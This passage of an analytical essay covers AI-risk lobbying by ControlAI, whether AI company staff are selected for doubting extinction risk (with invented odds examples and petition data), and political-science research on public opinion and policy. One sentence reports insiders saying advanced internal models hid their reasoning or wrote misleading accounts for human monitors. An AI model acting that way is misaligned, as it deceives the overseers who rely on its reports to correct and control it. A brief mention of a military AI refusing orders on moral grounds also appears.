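ControlAI has begun to repeat the method abroad. By March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers in all, according to its founder, Andrea Miotti (2026). In the previous two months, the number briefed in Canada and Germany had risen from about 50 to over 100, with one member of staff in each country. By May the Canadian adviser alone had met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. Miotti says this work led to a series of hearings on AI risk and superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament, where he and several other critics of the race testified. A hearing is a more substantial result than a signature because politicians can question witnesses at length and in public, but it doesn't commit anyone to a policy.

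In the United States, ControlAI had met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 congressional offices by May, so most of those meetings were with staff, who can pass on a warning but can't vote. ControlAI asks American politicians for a global prohibition, which goes much further than the British statement. The figures for all three countries count only briefings, so they don't show whether Britain's 48.5% would be repeated elsewhere or with a stronger request.

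Some American politicians have voiced similar fears at events ControlAI didn't arrange. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes a House committee hearing on competition with China at which Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, called superintelligence one of the largest existential threats we face. She was responding to a witness who had just said the same, so she too had been briefed, in a sense.

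Politicians raise a wider range of worries when the agenda is more open. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Representative Min, 2026) describes a congressional roundtable in April 2026 where one member was concerned that federal workers were giving sensitive data to chatbots, and another asked whether to outlaw AI pornography that uses a real person's likeness. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that an AI system might stop American forces from killing an enemy because it judged the act immoral. Like ControlAI, he was worried about AI that disobeys people, but a military AI that always obeyed orders would apparently have satisfied him.

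## Are AI company staff selected for doubting the danger?

People who work at AI companies have had more chances to hear the case for danger than almost any politician ControlAI has briefed, yet most of them keep building AI. Yudkowsky and Soares try to explain this in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that the people who understood the threat "simply didn't start AI companies", and that the founders had "found some way to convince themselves that everything would be fine".

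Yudkowsky and Soares say they know that nearly all the founders had seen the arguments, because they talked to many of them beforehand. They also give other explanations, including money, overconfidence and getting used to risk. Writers on AI safety forums extend the idea from founders to ordinary employees. They say people who fear extinction either refuse to join a company like OpenAI or join, feel sidelined and leave.

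The claim about founders is hard to test as worded. Shortly before co-founding OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg once put the chance of extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". If building AI is taken as proof that they didn't genuinely understand the threat, no founder could be a counterexample.

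One testable version of the claim is that people who see extinction as a serious possibility, say a chance of 10% or more, make up a smaller share of AI company staff than of everyone qualified to work there. This section calls those people "worried" and everyone else "doubters".

### Who joins, who leaves and who changes their mind

A company could end up with few staff who worry about AI's dangers in four ways. Worried people may not apply. The company may reject more of those who do, perhaps without meaning to, because interviewers who like enthusiasm will prefer candidates who don't mention the risk of human extinction. Worried employees may quit sooner than doubters. Or they may stay but stop worrying, because they are well paid, feel loyal to the company, and work every day with people they like who aren't worried.

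Only applications, hiring and departures are selection effects, because they sort people without changing anyone's mind. They could leave a company staffed almost entirely by doubters even if most qualified people were worried, so the staff's doubts would be weak evidence about the danger. A change of mind is harder to interpret, because it could come from money or company loyalty, or from learning something about AI that outsiders don't know.

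The effect of selection is easiest to calculate with odds, which here means the number of worried people divided by the number of doubters:

odds among staff = odds in the talent pool × (worried joining rate ÷ doubters' joining rate) × (worried staying rate ÷ doubters' staying rate)

Suppose 1,000 people are qualified to work at an AI company and 300 of them are worried. If 5% of the worried and 20% of the doubters join, the company gets 15 worried people and 140 doubters, so about 10% of its staff are worried. The formula gives the same ratio of worried people to doubters, 300/700 × 5/20 = 0.107, or about one to nine.

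Moderate biases in who applies and who gets hired can combine into a strong one. If half of the doubters apply and the company hires 40% of those applicants, 20% of doubters join. If a quarter of the worried people apply and the company hires 20% of those applicants, 5% of worried people join. In this example, worried people are half as likely to apply and, if they apply, half as likely to be hired, so they are a quarter as likely to join.

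Suppose another company advertises itself as the safe one, and 25% of the worried people join it. It gets 75 worried people and the same 140 doubters, so about 35% of its staff are worried, a higher share than in the talent pool. Departures can then undo this. The table shows both companies three years later, assuming half of the worried staff and four-fifths of the doubters have stayed.

| Invented company | Worried recruits | Doubting recruits | Worried share at first | Worried share after three years |
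|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts worried people off | 15 | 140 | 10% | 6% |
| Attracts worried people | 75 | 140 | 35% | 25% |

The company that attracts worried people recruits more of them, but it ends up with a smaller share of them than there is in the talent pool. The direction of selection therefore depends on the company and on whether we look at its new recruits or its long-serving staff.

Staff changing their minds can also hide strong selection. Suppose nobody leaves the company that puts worried people off, and a fifth of its doubters become worried after seeing what unreleased models can do. That adds 28 worried people to the original 15 and raises their share from 10% to 28%, close to the talent pool's 30%. A researcher who surveyed the staff then would wrongly conclude that the company had not selected for doubt.

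### What AI researchers say they fear

Surveys of AI researchers in general give some idea of views in the talent pool. A University College London team asked over 4,000 researchers in industry, academia and government, "What worries you most about AI?" The team reported in RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that existential threat was not the researchers' main worry. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% of those surveyed saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% thought the two were roughly equal, and 9% saw more risks.

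This is weaker evidence of doubt than it seems, because an open question about people's biggest worry measures what comes to mind first. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, as Kestin and Soares note. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can reasonably name misinformation as their main worry, since they consider it much more likely.

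A median of 5% also means that, by the 10% standard, more than half of the researchers who answered were doubters. Many of the researchers in these surveys have never worked for an AI company, so no company's hiring or firing can explain their views. If most of the talent pool are doubters, a company that hired at random would also employ mostly doubters. To support the selection claim, a survey would have to show that staff are less worried than equally qualified outsiders.

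Some people who fear AI probably avoid the whole field, which could select for doubters before companies hire anyone. But others enter the field because of their fear, and nobody has counted either group.

Staff may also doubt the danger because they don't know the arguments for it. Most of the experts Field surveyed in 2025 were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, one of the main reasons people fear advanced AI. If staff are similar, many may never have considered it. That would fit the awareness argument's premise that people haven't heard the case, but it would also explain the doubts without a selection effect.

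Surveys select people too. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take its survey, and Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective. If sceptics often did the same, the survey overstated how worried the field was.

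The formula for company staff also works for survey respondents, with response rates in place of joining rates. Of the 20,000 researchers invited, 2,778 responded, or about 14%. Suppose that 30% of those invited were worried, and that 20% of the worried but only about 11% of the doubters responded. The respondents would then include 1,200 worried people and 1,578 doubters, and the survey would report that 43% of researchers were worried. We don't know whether the actual response rates differed this way. They could also have differed in the other direction, if worried researchers were too busy with safety work to fill in a questionnaire.

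An extreme case is the audience that came to hear Soares at Harvard, whose median before the talk was in the 40–60% range, compared with the AI researchers' median of 5%. Kestin and Soares attribute the gap partly to who chose to attend, though the question and the date also differed.

Researchers may have become more worried since these surveys. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. People can want this for reasons other than extinction, but the result is very different from the mood of 2024. If researchers have become more worried, companies' new recruits would be more worried too, even if companies recruited as before. If the worried share of the invented talent pool rose from 30% to 50%, the worried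 share of new recruits at the company that puts worried people off would rise from 10% to 20%. So more staff speaking out doesn't necessarily mean that companies have stopped selecting for doubt.

### Worried people inside the companies

Some people who take the danger seriously do work at AI companies. The heads of three leading companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and co-founders Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah also signed it, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025).

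A signature on that statement doesn't show how likely the signatory thinks extinction is, but some staff have given numbers. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic's alignment science team estimated the chance at more than 10% within a decade, in a post that also said he believed the company was trying its best. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, also confirmed that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, Fortune (2026) reported. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance at 10% or more and called it "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

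Hubinger's job, though, is to prevent the outcome he fears. People who think the risk is close to zero are unlikely to spend a career on alignment, so safety teams tend to attract those already worried about it. A critic can discount their fears by the same logic that campaigners use to discount other staff's doubts about the danger, but that logic doesn't show who is right about AI.

Warnings from people who make models more capable are better evidence against the selection claim. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, gave one such warning. Drake Thomas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote that he would burn his shares "to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of surviving. Anna Wang, who moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called Coxon's view "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Both posts appear in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), a collection of warnings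 by nine researchers. But people tend to know colleagues who think like them, and nine people who chose to speak up can't show what is typical at companies with thousands of staff.

The reporting that covers the most people is *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published in November. It drew on more than two dozen sources and found that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Researchers reported that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the humans who monitor them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

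The story's two dozen sources equal only about 0.15% of the roughly 16,000 people who work at the two companies, and some of the sources were outsiders. Worried employees also have more reason to talk to a journalist about safety. If 10% of staff were worried, but worried people were 20 times as likely to talk, about 69% of the sources would be worried. The word "many" in the story could therefore mean a tenth of the staff or most of them.

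An employee who thinks a model is too dangerous to release may also be thinking of cyberattacks. AI companies' models had already caused several security incidents that year, so an employee could want to withhold a model without believing that AI might cause human extinction.

Still, the story suggests that some employees grew more worried after they joined. Mills reports that the latest breakthroughs shocked researchers at both companies. Matthew Rahtz, a Google research engineer, wrote that recent progress had shocked him even after three years of evaluating what AI can do. Geoff Penington of OpenAI used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, but now wrote, "I kind of wish it was harder". The idea that pay and colleagues wear down people's fears does not explain these cases.

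### Differences between companies

The most useful data on staff come from Pacing the Frontier (2026), a petition that employees of several AI companies published on 28 July. It warned of "a real risk" that AI development would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

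That evening, Andrew Trask divided the number of signatures from each of three companies by its employee count on LinkedIn. The blogger thezvi reproduces the results in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed | Senior signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | The chief executive and four other co-founders |
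| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | The chief scientist and the chief research officer |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | The chief strategy officer and the head of AI safety |

Anthropic's staff were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's and five times as likely as Google DeepMind's. This is roughly what we would expect if Anthropic's reputation for safety attracts people who are worried about AI. TechSpot reports that Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, described a similar difference. He said that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas people at Anthropic understand them well.

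But the differences in signing don't measure differences in belief. An Anthropic employee could see the chief executive's name on the list and know that signing was safe. News of a petition also spreads through friends, so a company where the petition started could have more signatures even if its staff were no more worried. Trask's figure for Google DeepMind is probably too high, because some of the Google employees on the list work in other parts of Google. One is a security officer for Google Cloud's media and entertainment customers.

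For the same reasons, we can't conclude that the 90% of Anthropic's staff who hadn't signed are doubters. Some hadn't seen the petition on its first day, some never sign petitions, and some presumably thought it was too weak. Others may have feared for their careers. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list saved the same day, when 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous. Almost a quarter of signatories therefore withheld their names from a fairly mild statement that several of their bosses had signed.

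The statement also doesn't mention extinction, so signing it doesn't imply a fear of extinction. Thezvi thinks the omission was deliberate, because it let people sign without agreeing on how bad things might get. The signatories include safety researchers, but also a recruiter, salespeople, and at least five OpenAI employees who gave pretraining as their job. They all agree that the world should be able to slow AI down, but some may put the chance of extinction at 1% and others at 50%.

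Other companies are harder to judge. Meta had 62 signatories on akrolsmir's list, including its chief scientist, although no Meta leader had signed the 2023 statement when it came out. People at Meta may have changed their minds, or Meta may have hired different people. Thezvi noticed that xAI, Elon Musk's company, was conspicuously missing. The Future of Life Institute found that the leaders of the Chinese company DeepSeek don't discuss extreme risks at all. But the Chinese government has told the company not to talk to the media without approval, so their silence is weak evidence of what they believe.

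A survey of staff would be far better evidence than a petition, but none seems to ask how likely they think extinction is. AIWI, a nonprofit that works to protect AI company employees, has invited staff at six companies to take an anonymous survey about concerns they could raise and what stops them from speaking up. AIWI says it won't compare companies. *New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, found overwhelming support for practices such as outside audits and safety tests before release, but it covered only 51 experts, some of whom worked at universities and nonprofits. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely could also support all of those practices.

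Even a small survey would be informative. If 10% of one company's staff and 35% of another's were worried, a random sample of 50 people from each would very probably show the difference, since the 25-point gap would be about three standard errors. The main difficulty would be getting honest responses, because staff would have to trust that their employer would never see their answers. To separate selection from changes of mind, researchers would also have to survey people when they receive a job offer, including those who turn it down, and again when they leave.

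### Do the people who know most worry least?

Company staff may doubt the danger because they know more about AI than the people who warn of it. Someone who fixes a model's silly mistakes every day may struggle to imagine its successor taking over the world. If this is why they doubt, campaigners should take those doubts seriously instead of attributing them to selective hiring.

Most of the available evidence suggests that they are not. Coxon said that senior employees were the more concerned ones. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Thezvi estimates that the best-known researchers signed the July petition at a far higher rate than staff at the three companies overall, about 4% of whom signed. *What to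 Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), which draws on interviews with 25 AI researchers, reports that researchers at top companies worry more about automating their own job than any other. They fear that an AI able to do AI research could design a better version of itself, which could then design an even better one.

Long-serving staff seem to be more worried than newcomers. If worried people tended to leave, we would expect the opposite, so this counts against a strong effect of departures.

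But senior staff differ from junior staff in more than knowledge. Many of them joined when the companies were small and talked more about safety than about sales. A company with 10,000 employees has to hire plenty of people who just want an interesting, well-paid job. Senior staff can also speak more freely, because they are harder to replace and often already rich. The petition's organisers seem to have focused on well-known people, which would raise the number of famous signatories even if junior staff were just as worried.

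It is also unclear which kind of knowledge matters most. Pretraining engineers know how to make a model more capable, but may have spent very little time thinking about how to control one that is smarter than its makers. Alignment researchers have thought about that for years, but they probably chose the field because they were worried about the danger. No large group of experts took up the study of superintelligence for reasons unrelated to whether they thought it was dangerous.

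### Building it anyway

Many of the worried employees have kept their jobs, and a tendency to hire people who doubt the danger can't explain why. Coxon argues that Anthropic's staff believe no one else will act responsibly, so they have to build advanced AI first despite the risk. The July statement gives a similar reason, that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), America's AI developers were coming to agree that progress might soon have to slow, but that no single company could risk slowing down first.

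Others join to reduce the danger from inside. Alignment researchers need access to the most capable models, and AI companies have them. An engineer might also think a careful company at the front can set a good example or persuade governments to act. Some of these people may be right, but it is suspicious that staff at several competing companies can all believe the world is safer with their own company in the lead.

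Yudkowsky and Soares describe a more selfish calculation, though they think people exaggerate its importance. An engineer might believe that AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and that her own work raises this by one ten-thousandth of a percentage point. To her, 20.0001% looks the same as 20%, and the salary is very large. But with eight billion lives at stake, that increase amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. If 10,000 colleagues reason the same way and their contributions add up, they raise the chance of extinction by one percentage point.

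Yudkowsky and Soares think a more important reason is that AI researchers have become used to risks that other engineers would never accept. Engineers generally design a bridge so that the chance of serious structural failure over fifty years is below 1 in 100,000. Hubinger's estimate for extinction is at least 10,000 times as high. Yudkowsky and Soares cite anaesthetists as a precedent. For decades, anaesthetists accepted between one and ten deaths per 10,000 operations, then adopted a simple set of monitoring standards and cut the death rate by a factor of about 100. One explanation is that they had compared themselves with surgeons, who had worse results, and thought they were doing well.

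This suggests a different kind of selection. Two equally qualified researchers may both put the chance of extinction at 10%. One finds that intolerable and refuses a job at an AI company, while the other focuses on the 90% chance of things going well and accepts. If many researchers decide this way, staff could give the same estimates as outsiders but be willing to impose more risk on everyone else. To detect this difference, a survey would have to ask not only how likely extinction is, but also what chance of it would be too high to continue.

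Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that some people who say AI might kill everyone don't quite believe it, because they show no grief or horror when they say it. The voters who told The Argument that extinction was likely but didn't rank AI among their top issues may not quite believe it either. But it's risky to judge belief by mood. Doctors on a cancer ward make jokes without doubting that their patients are dying. What people give up is better evidence of what they believe. Thomas gave up nothing by offering to burn his shares, whereas quitting, as Coxon did, usually means giving up a high salary and perhaps some shares.

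Staff who worry about the danger but keep building AI are a bigger problem for the awareness argument than staff who doubt the danger. They have heard the case and believe it, and many of them support some way of slowing down. A campaigner can answer that this is why governments have to step in, because a law would bind all the companies at once and no employee would have to act alone. In July, more than a thousand of the staff asked for help with something like this. But governments face the same problem with each other. Lord Markham's fear that North Korea would build superintelligence first is much like the engineer's excuse that someone else would build it anyway.

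### What happens if the worried leave?

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published on 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to quit. If they do, the claim that AI companies are full of people who doubt the danger will become more accurate.

The invented company that attracts worried people has 75 of them and 140 doubters. If 30 of the worried leave, their share of the staff drops from 35% to 24%. The company then hires 30 replacements. If worried people have become as reluctant to join as they are to join the other company, only about three of the 30 will be worried, and the share will fall to 22%. At the company that puts worried people off, losing worried staff at the same rate would mean six departures and lower their share from 10% to 6%.

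The main argument against Bengio's advice is that the company with the most worried staff would lose the most people. This could weaken a relatively careful company and leave its less careful rivals untouched.

How much this matters depends partly on who leaves. If a worried pretraining engineer quits, the company may build its next model a little more slowly, whereas losing an alignment researcher may leave fewer people to check the model without delaying it. Alignment researchers fit the description "safety-minded" better than most of their colleagues do, so the call may remove more safety work than engineering. But if people like the chief scientists who signed the July petition left together, replacing them would be very difficult at any salary.

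People who leave can also speak more freely. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind in June 2026 and said in September that many researchers there believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Hubinger and Marks showed that current employees can give such warnings too, and the public may take a warning more seriously from someone who still works at the company. If all the worried staff left, a company could truthfully say that none of its employees thinks it is going to kill anyone.

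The strongest reason for worried staff to stay would be that they change what their companies do. Mills's sources were pessimistic about this. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and staff with direct knowledge of the strongest models feared executives would put profit before safety. But OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. If pressure from staff contributed to those decisions, a company without worried staff might not have made them.

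## When does public concern change policy?

The awareness argument assumes that governments act when enough voters want them to. Political scientists have tested this assumption on thousands of issues other than AI. In the most famous study, *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence" on US government policy.

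### Do ordinary voters have any influence?

Martin Gilens and his assistants gathered 1,779 questions from surveys conducted between 1981 and 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in federal policy. He estimated support for each change among people with middle incomes and among people at the 90th income percentile, a rough proxy for the wealthy, who earned about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. The team also recorded which side, if any, 43 powerful interest groups took, and whether the government made the change within four years.

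The views of average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups each predict policy when considered separately. But in Gilens and Page's statistical model, which estimates the effect of each while holding the other two constant, a proposal had about a 30% chance of adoption whether a tiny minority or a large majority of average citizens favoured it. When support among the affluent rose from one in five to four in five, the chance rose from 18% to 45%. Interest groups made a similar difference. Average citizens still often get what they want, but Gilens and Page think this is only because richer people want it too.

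They also found, without relying on the model, that when 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time. They attribute this to the many ways of blocking a law in the American system. Changes favored by narrow majorities happened about 30% of the time. A campaigner with a poll showing 80% support should therefore expect to lose more often than not, at least within four years.

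Critics reply that rich and middle-income Americans agree too often for anyone to tell which group the government is following. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, used the same data and found that majorities of both groups agreed on 89.6% of the policies. Of the 185 disagreements, the rich won 98 and the middle won 87, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But when only the rich wanted a change, it happened 37% of the time, compared with 26% when only the middle did.

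In earlier work, Gilens had tried to get around the overlap by keeping only the policies on which two groups' support differed by more than ten points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that this can make a group look powerless when it isn't. An invented example with four policies shows how:

| Policy | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Chance of becoming law |
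|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| B | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| C | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| D | 70% | 50% | 30% |

These numbers are consistent with the rich and the poor having equal influence, even though support among the poor seems to make no difference. A policy's chance of becoming law averages 30% whether 30%, 50% or 70% of the poor favour it, but rises from 20% to 30% to 40% as support among the rich rises through the same levels. From A to B, and from C to D, support rises by 20 points in both groups and the chance of a law rises by 10 points. A and B, which the rich like more than the poor do, start with a ten-point advantage, perhaps because business lobbyists also like them.

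The same numbers are also consistent with only the rich having influence, since the chance of a law rises exactly in step with their support. Enns accepts that Gilens's data can't distinguish between these two possibilities, so they don't show whether the government listens to the poor or the middle class. He thinks the 2014 model can't settle the matter either, because its results depend heavily on an assumption about errors in the polling data. When he analyses the public as a whole, he finds that policy responds to opinion about as much as to interest groups.

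This dispute goes back to 2015, when Omar Bashir argued that Gilens and Page's test greatly underestimates the influence of middle-income citizens (Nese 2015, *Testing Inferences about American Politics*). Gilens replied in *Simulating representation* (2016) that there was no reason to think the overlap in preferences had biased the results. In a 2026 exchange, *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires”*, the statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns whether the new critique changes the political conclusion much, since the rich still seem to have more influence. Enns answered that many people take the claim of zero influence literally, and that if it were true there would be nothing the public could do.

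Gelman's more modest view is probably right, and it fits the title of Persson and Sundell's (2024) cross-country comparison, *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*. The dispute over income may matter for AI policy, because people with lower incomes were substantially more concerned than average about AI's negative effects in the five-country survey that Trippenbach and colleagues draw on. A government that listened mainly to the better off would hear from the more optimistic part of the public. Gilens, Page and Enns all find that interest groups have independent influence, which matters a great deal when a law would hurt some of the world's richest companies.

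### Does it help if people care?

Public opinion seems to have more influence on policy when an issue is salient. Benjamin Page, Gilens's co-author, had reached a more hopeful conclusion in 1983 with Robert Shapiro. Page and Shapiro studied American opinion and policy from 1935 to 1979 and found that the two often changed in the same direction, especially when the change in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was salient. They also found that opinion affected policy more than policy affected opinion.

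This makes sense if politicians worry about losing votes. When few voters follow an issue, an official mostly hears from lobbyists and can do what they ask without losing votes at the next election. The size of the majority matters too. *Democratic deficit on salient issues* (2018) covers seven health and immigration policies and finds that American states were more likely to bring a policy into line with public opinion when the majority was larger.

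Jason Barabas found the opposite for national policy in *Democracy's Denominator*, which examined hundreds of issues on the American agenda between 1947 and 2000. Public opinion was mostly unrelated to what the government did, and the relationship was negative on highly salient issues that attracted media attention. Trippenbach and colleagues cite Barabas when they argue that elites decide policy on issues of low salience, but his results offer little support for the hope that making AI salient will let the public decide.

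One possible explanation is that issues leave the news once a government does what most people want. The issues that stay in the news for years, such as guns and abortion, would then be the ones on which the public has not got its way. Salience could therefore help majorities win even if it is correlated with failure in a list of famous disputes. This explanation is tentative, though, because nobody can randomly assign which issues become salient.

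### How a disaster opens a window

A government can deal with only a few issues at once, so campaigners first have to get theirs onto the agenda. The political scientist John Kingdon described three things that usually have to come together: a problem that officials recognise, a workable proposal, and a political mood in which politicians benefit from acting. He called the short period when all three are present a policy window.

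A sudden, visible harm, which political scientists call a focusing event, can create an opening for policy change. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Congress had argued over oil spill bills for more than a decade without passing a comprehensive law. The Oil Pollution Act became law in August 1990 and required new tankers to have double hulls.

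Congress could move this fast because it already had draft bills and years of argument behind them. The law also fitted the accident closely, making tankers safer but doing little to reduce the use of oil. If a cyberattack by an AI agent created an opportunity for new legislation, politicians would most naturally pass a law about cyberattacks. A campaigner who wanted a ban on superintelligence would have to explain why the attack called for one.

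Most periods of public concern pass without a new law. Anthony Downs described the usual course in 1972: people become alarmed, then enthusiastic about solving the problem, then aware of what they would have to give up to solve it, and finally bored. Opponents of a law can therefore wait for the anger to fade instead of winning the argument, for example by calling for an inquiry, which sounds responsible and can take a year.

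### Do politicians know what voters want?

Politicians can also fail to follow public opinion because they misjudge it. In 2012 and 2014, David Broockman and Christopher Skovron surveyed 3,765 American state politicians about what voters in their districts thought on nine issues. Politicians in both parties, especially Republicans, greatly overestimated how conservative their voters were. One likely reason is that Republican voters were more likely to contact them. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes found that senior staff in Congress made similar mistakes, and that those who relied most on business and conservative groups for information made the largest ones.

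If politicians make the same kind of mistake about AI, an awareness campaign could also succeed by telling them what voters already think, without changing any voter's mind. This would suit campaigners, because most Americans already support rules for AI.

An experiment in New Mexico suggests that telling legislators what their constituents want can change how they vote. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed more than 10,000 residents about the governor's spending proposals and sent district results to a randomly chosen half of the legislators. Those who received the results were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. But when Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter invited 2,346 legislators to look at an online summary of their constituents' opinions, only 11% did so, and those who looked were no better at estimating those opinions afterwards.

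The New Mexico legislators faced one imminent vote on a subject they probably had little polling about. AI is more like that subject than like abortion, on which most politicians settled their views long ago. ControlAI's advisers also bring polls to their meetings with politicians, so they don't depend on a politician clicking a link. But a politician who looks at the polls closely will learn that, although most voters want AI regulated, hardly any rank it among their top issues.

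### The nuclear freeze and *The Day After*

The nuclear freeze movement is probably the closest parallel to the campaign against superintelligence. In 1980 the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Americans had lived with the bomb for 35 years and already knew the danger, and the movement gave them a simple demand. In June 1982 as many as a million people rallied for disarmament in New York, and that November voters approved the freeze in eight of the nine states that held referendums on it.

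About seven in ten Americans supported a nuclear freeze in polls, but most opposed one that would leave the Soviet Union stronger. The House of Representatives passed a weakened, non-binding resolution in May 1983, but the Senate rejected a freeze that October, and the superpowers never adopted one. President Reagan, who had opposed the freeze throughout, won 49 states in 1984.

*The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, reached about 100 million Americans on 20 November 1983, three weeks after the Senate vote. No warning about AI has held an audience that large for two hours. William Adams and colleagues at George Washington University interviewed Americans by telephone just before and after the broadcast and found almost no change in their views on nuclear policy. A study by the psychologists Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak, cited by Trippenbach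 and colleagues, did find effects on some attitudes related to nuclear war. The film may have made people think harder about a danger they already feared without changing what they wanted done about it.

The film did affect Reagan, who saw it in October and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". In January 1984 he gave a more conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union, and in December 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to eliminate a whole class of nuclear missiles.

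The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the anti-nuclear movement much of the credit for this change. But Reagan had hated nuclear weapons long before the film, and he was frightened to learn that a NATO exercise in November 1983 had alarmed Soviet leaders. The treaty also depended on Gorbachev, who inherited a failing economy in 1985 and had good reasons to spend less on weapons. Without him, the movement might have achieved little more than a resolution. We can say with confidence only that the protests made arms control more attractive to a president who was already open to it.

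### The Big Ask

Friends of the Earth had more success in Britain. In May 2005 it launched the Big Ask, a campaign for a law that would make the government cut carbon emissions every year. Most Britons had already heard of climate change, so the campaign focused on getting them to contact their MPs, and nearly 200,000 did. Almost two-thirds of MPs backed the proposal. The Climate Change Act, which set a target of cutting emissions 80% by 2050, became law in November 2008. Only a handful of MPs voted against it.

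The campaign had lucky timing. David Cameron became leader of the Conservatives in December 2005 and took up the environment to show that his party had changed. In September 2006 he joined the call for a climate bill, which made it embarrassing for the Labour government to do less. A month later the economist Nicholas Stern published a government review that found climate change would cost far more than preventing it. Some large companies also asked for a clear long-term policy.

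The environment was never voters' main concern. Even when concern peaked in early 2007, only about a fifth of Britons named it as an important issue, and by the time the Act passed they were worrying about the financial crisis. The bill survived because both main parties had already committed to it. This suggests that public concern can change policy even if it later fades, as long as party leaders make promises while it is high.

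It also helped that much of the cost lay in the future. The Act set a target for 2050 and interim five-year limits on emissions, but it didn't close any particular power station. A ban on superintelligence would immediately stop a few companies from doing what their investors are paying for. Parliament passed the Act without waiting for other countries, whereas a ban in Britain alone would leave the leading American companies free to continue at home.

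### Nine in ten Americans and six missing votes

On 14 December 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Afterwards, about 90% of Americans supported background checks on all gun buyers, and the president wanted a law. Few issues have had both such broad support and such a terrible event to draw attention to them. In April 2013, a proposal to extend checks to sales at gun shows and online got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed.

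The Senate's rules explain part of this, since a simple majority was in favour. Another reason is that opponents cared more. In a 2017 Pew survey, 21% of gun owners had contacted a public official about gun policy, compared with 12% of other people. Gilens and Page found that gun owners' groups tend to take positions contrary to what the average American wants.

A politician can lose votes by siding with nine-tenths of the public. Suppose 90 of every 100 voters favour background checks and 10 oppose them, but only 1% of supporters would change their vote over the issue, compared with 20% of opponents. A politician who backs the checks gains 0.9 votes and loses 2.

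The 90% support was also weaker than it looked. In 2016, Maine voters rejected a measure to require background checks on most private gun sales, and Nevada voters passed one with just over 50%. Most people who tell pollsters they support a policy have not yet heard its opponents' advertisements, and the same is true of most people who say they support a halt to superintelligence.

Congress passed a gun law in June 2022, a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas. It tightened checks on buyers under 21 and gave states money for crisis programmes, but it didn't require checks on all sales. In Britain, a gunman killed 16 children and their teacher at a school in Dunblane in March 1996, and within two years Parliament had banned almost all private handguns. Britain's gun owners were fewer and less organised than America's, and a British government with a majority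 can usually pass what it wants.

### A danger nobody has experienced

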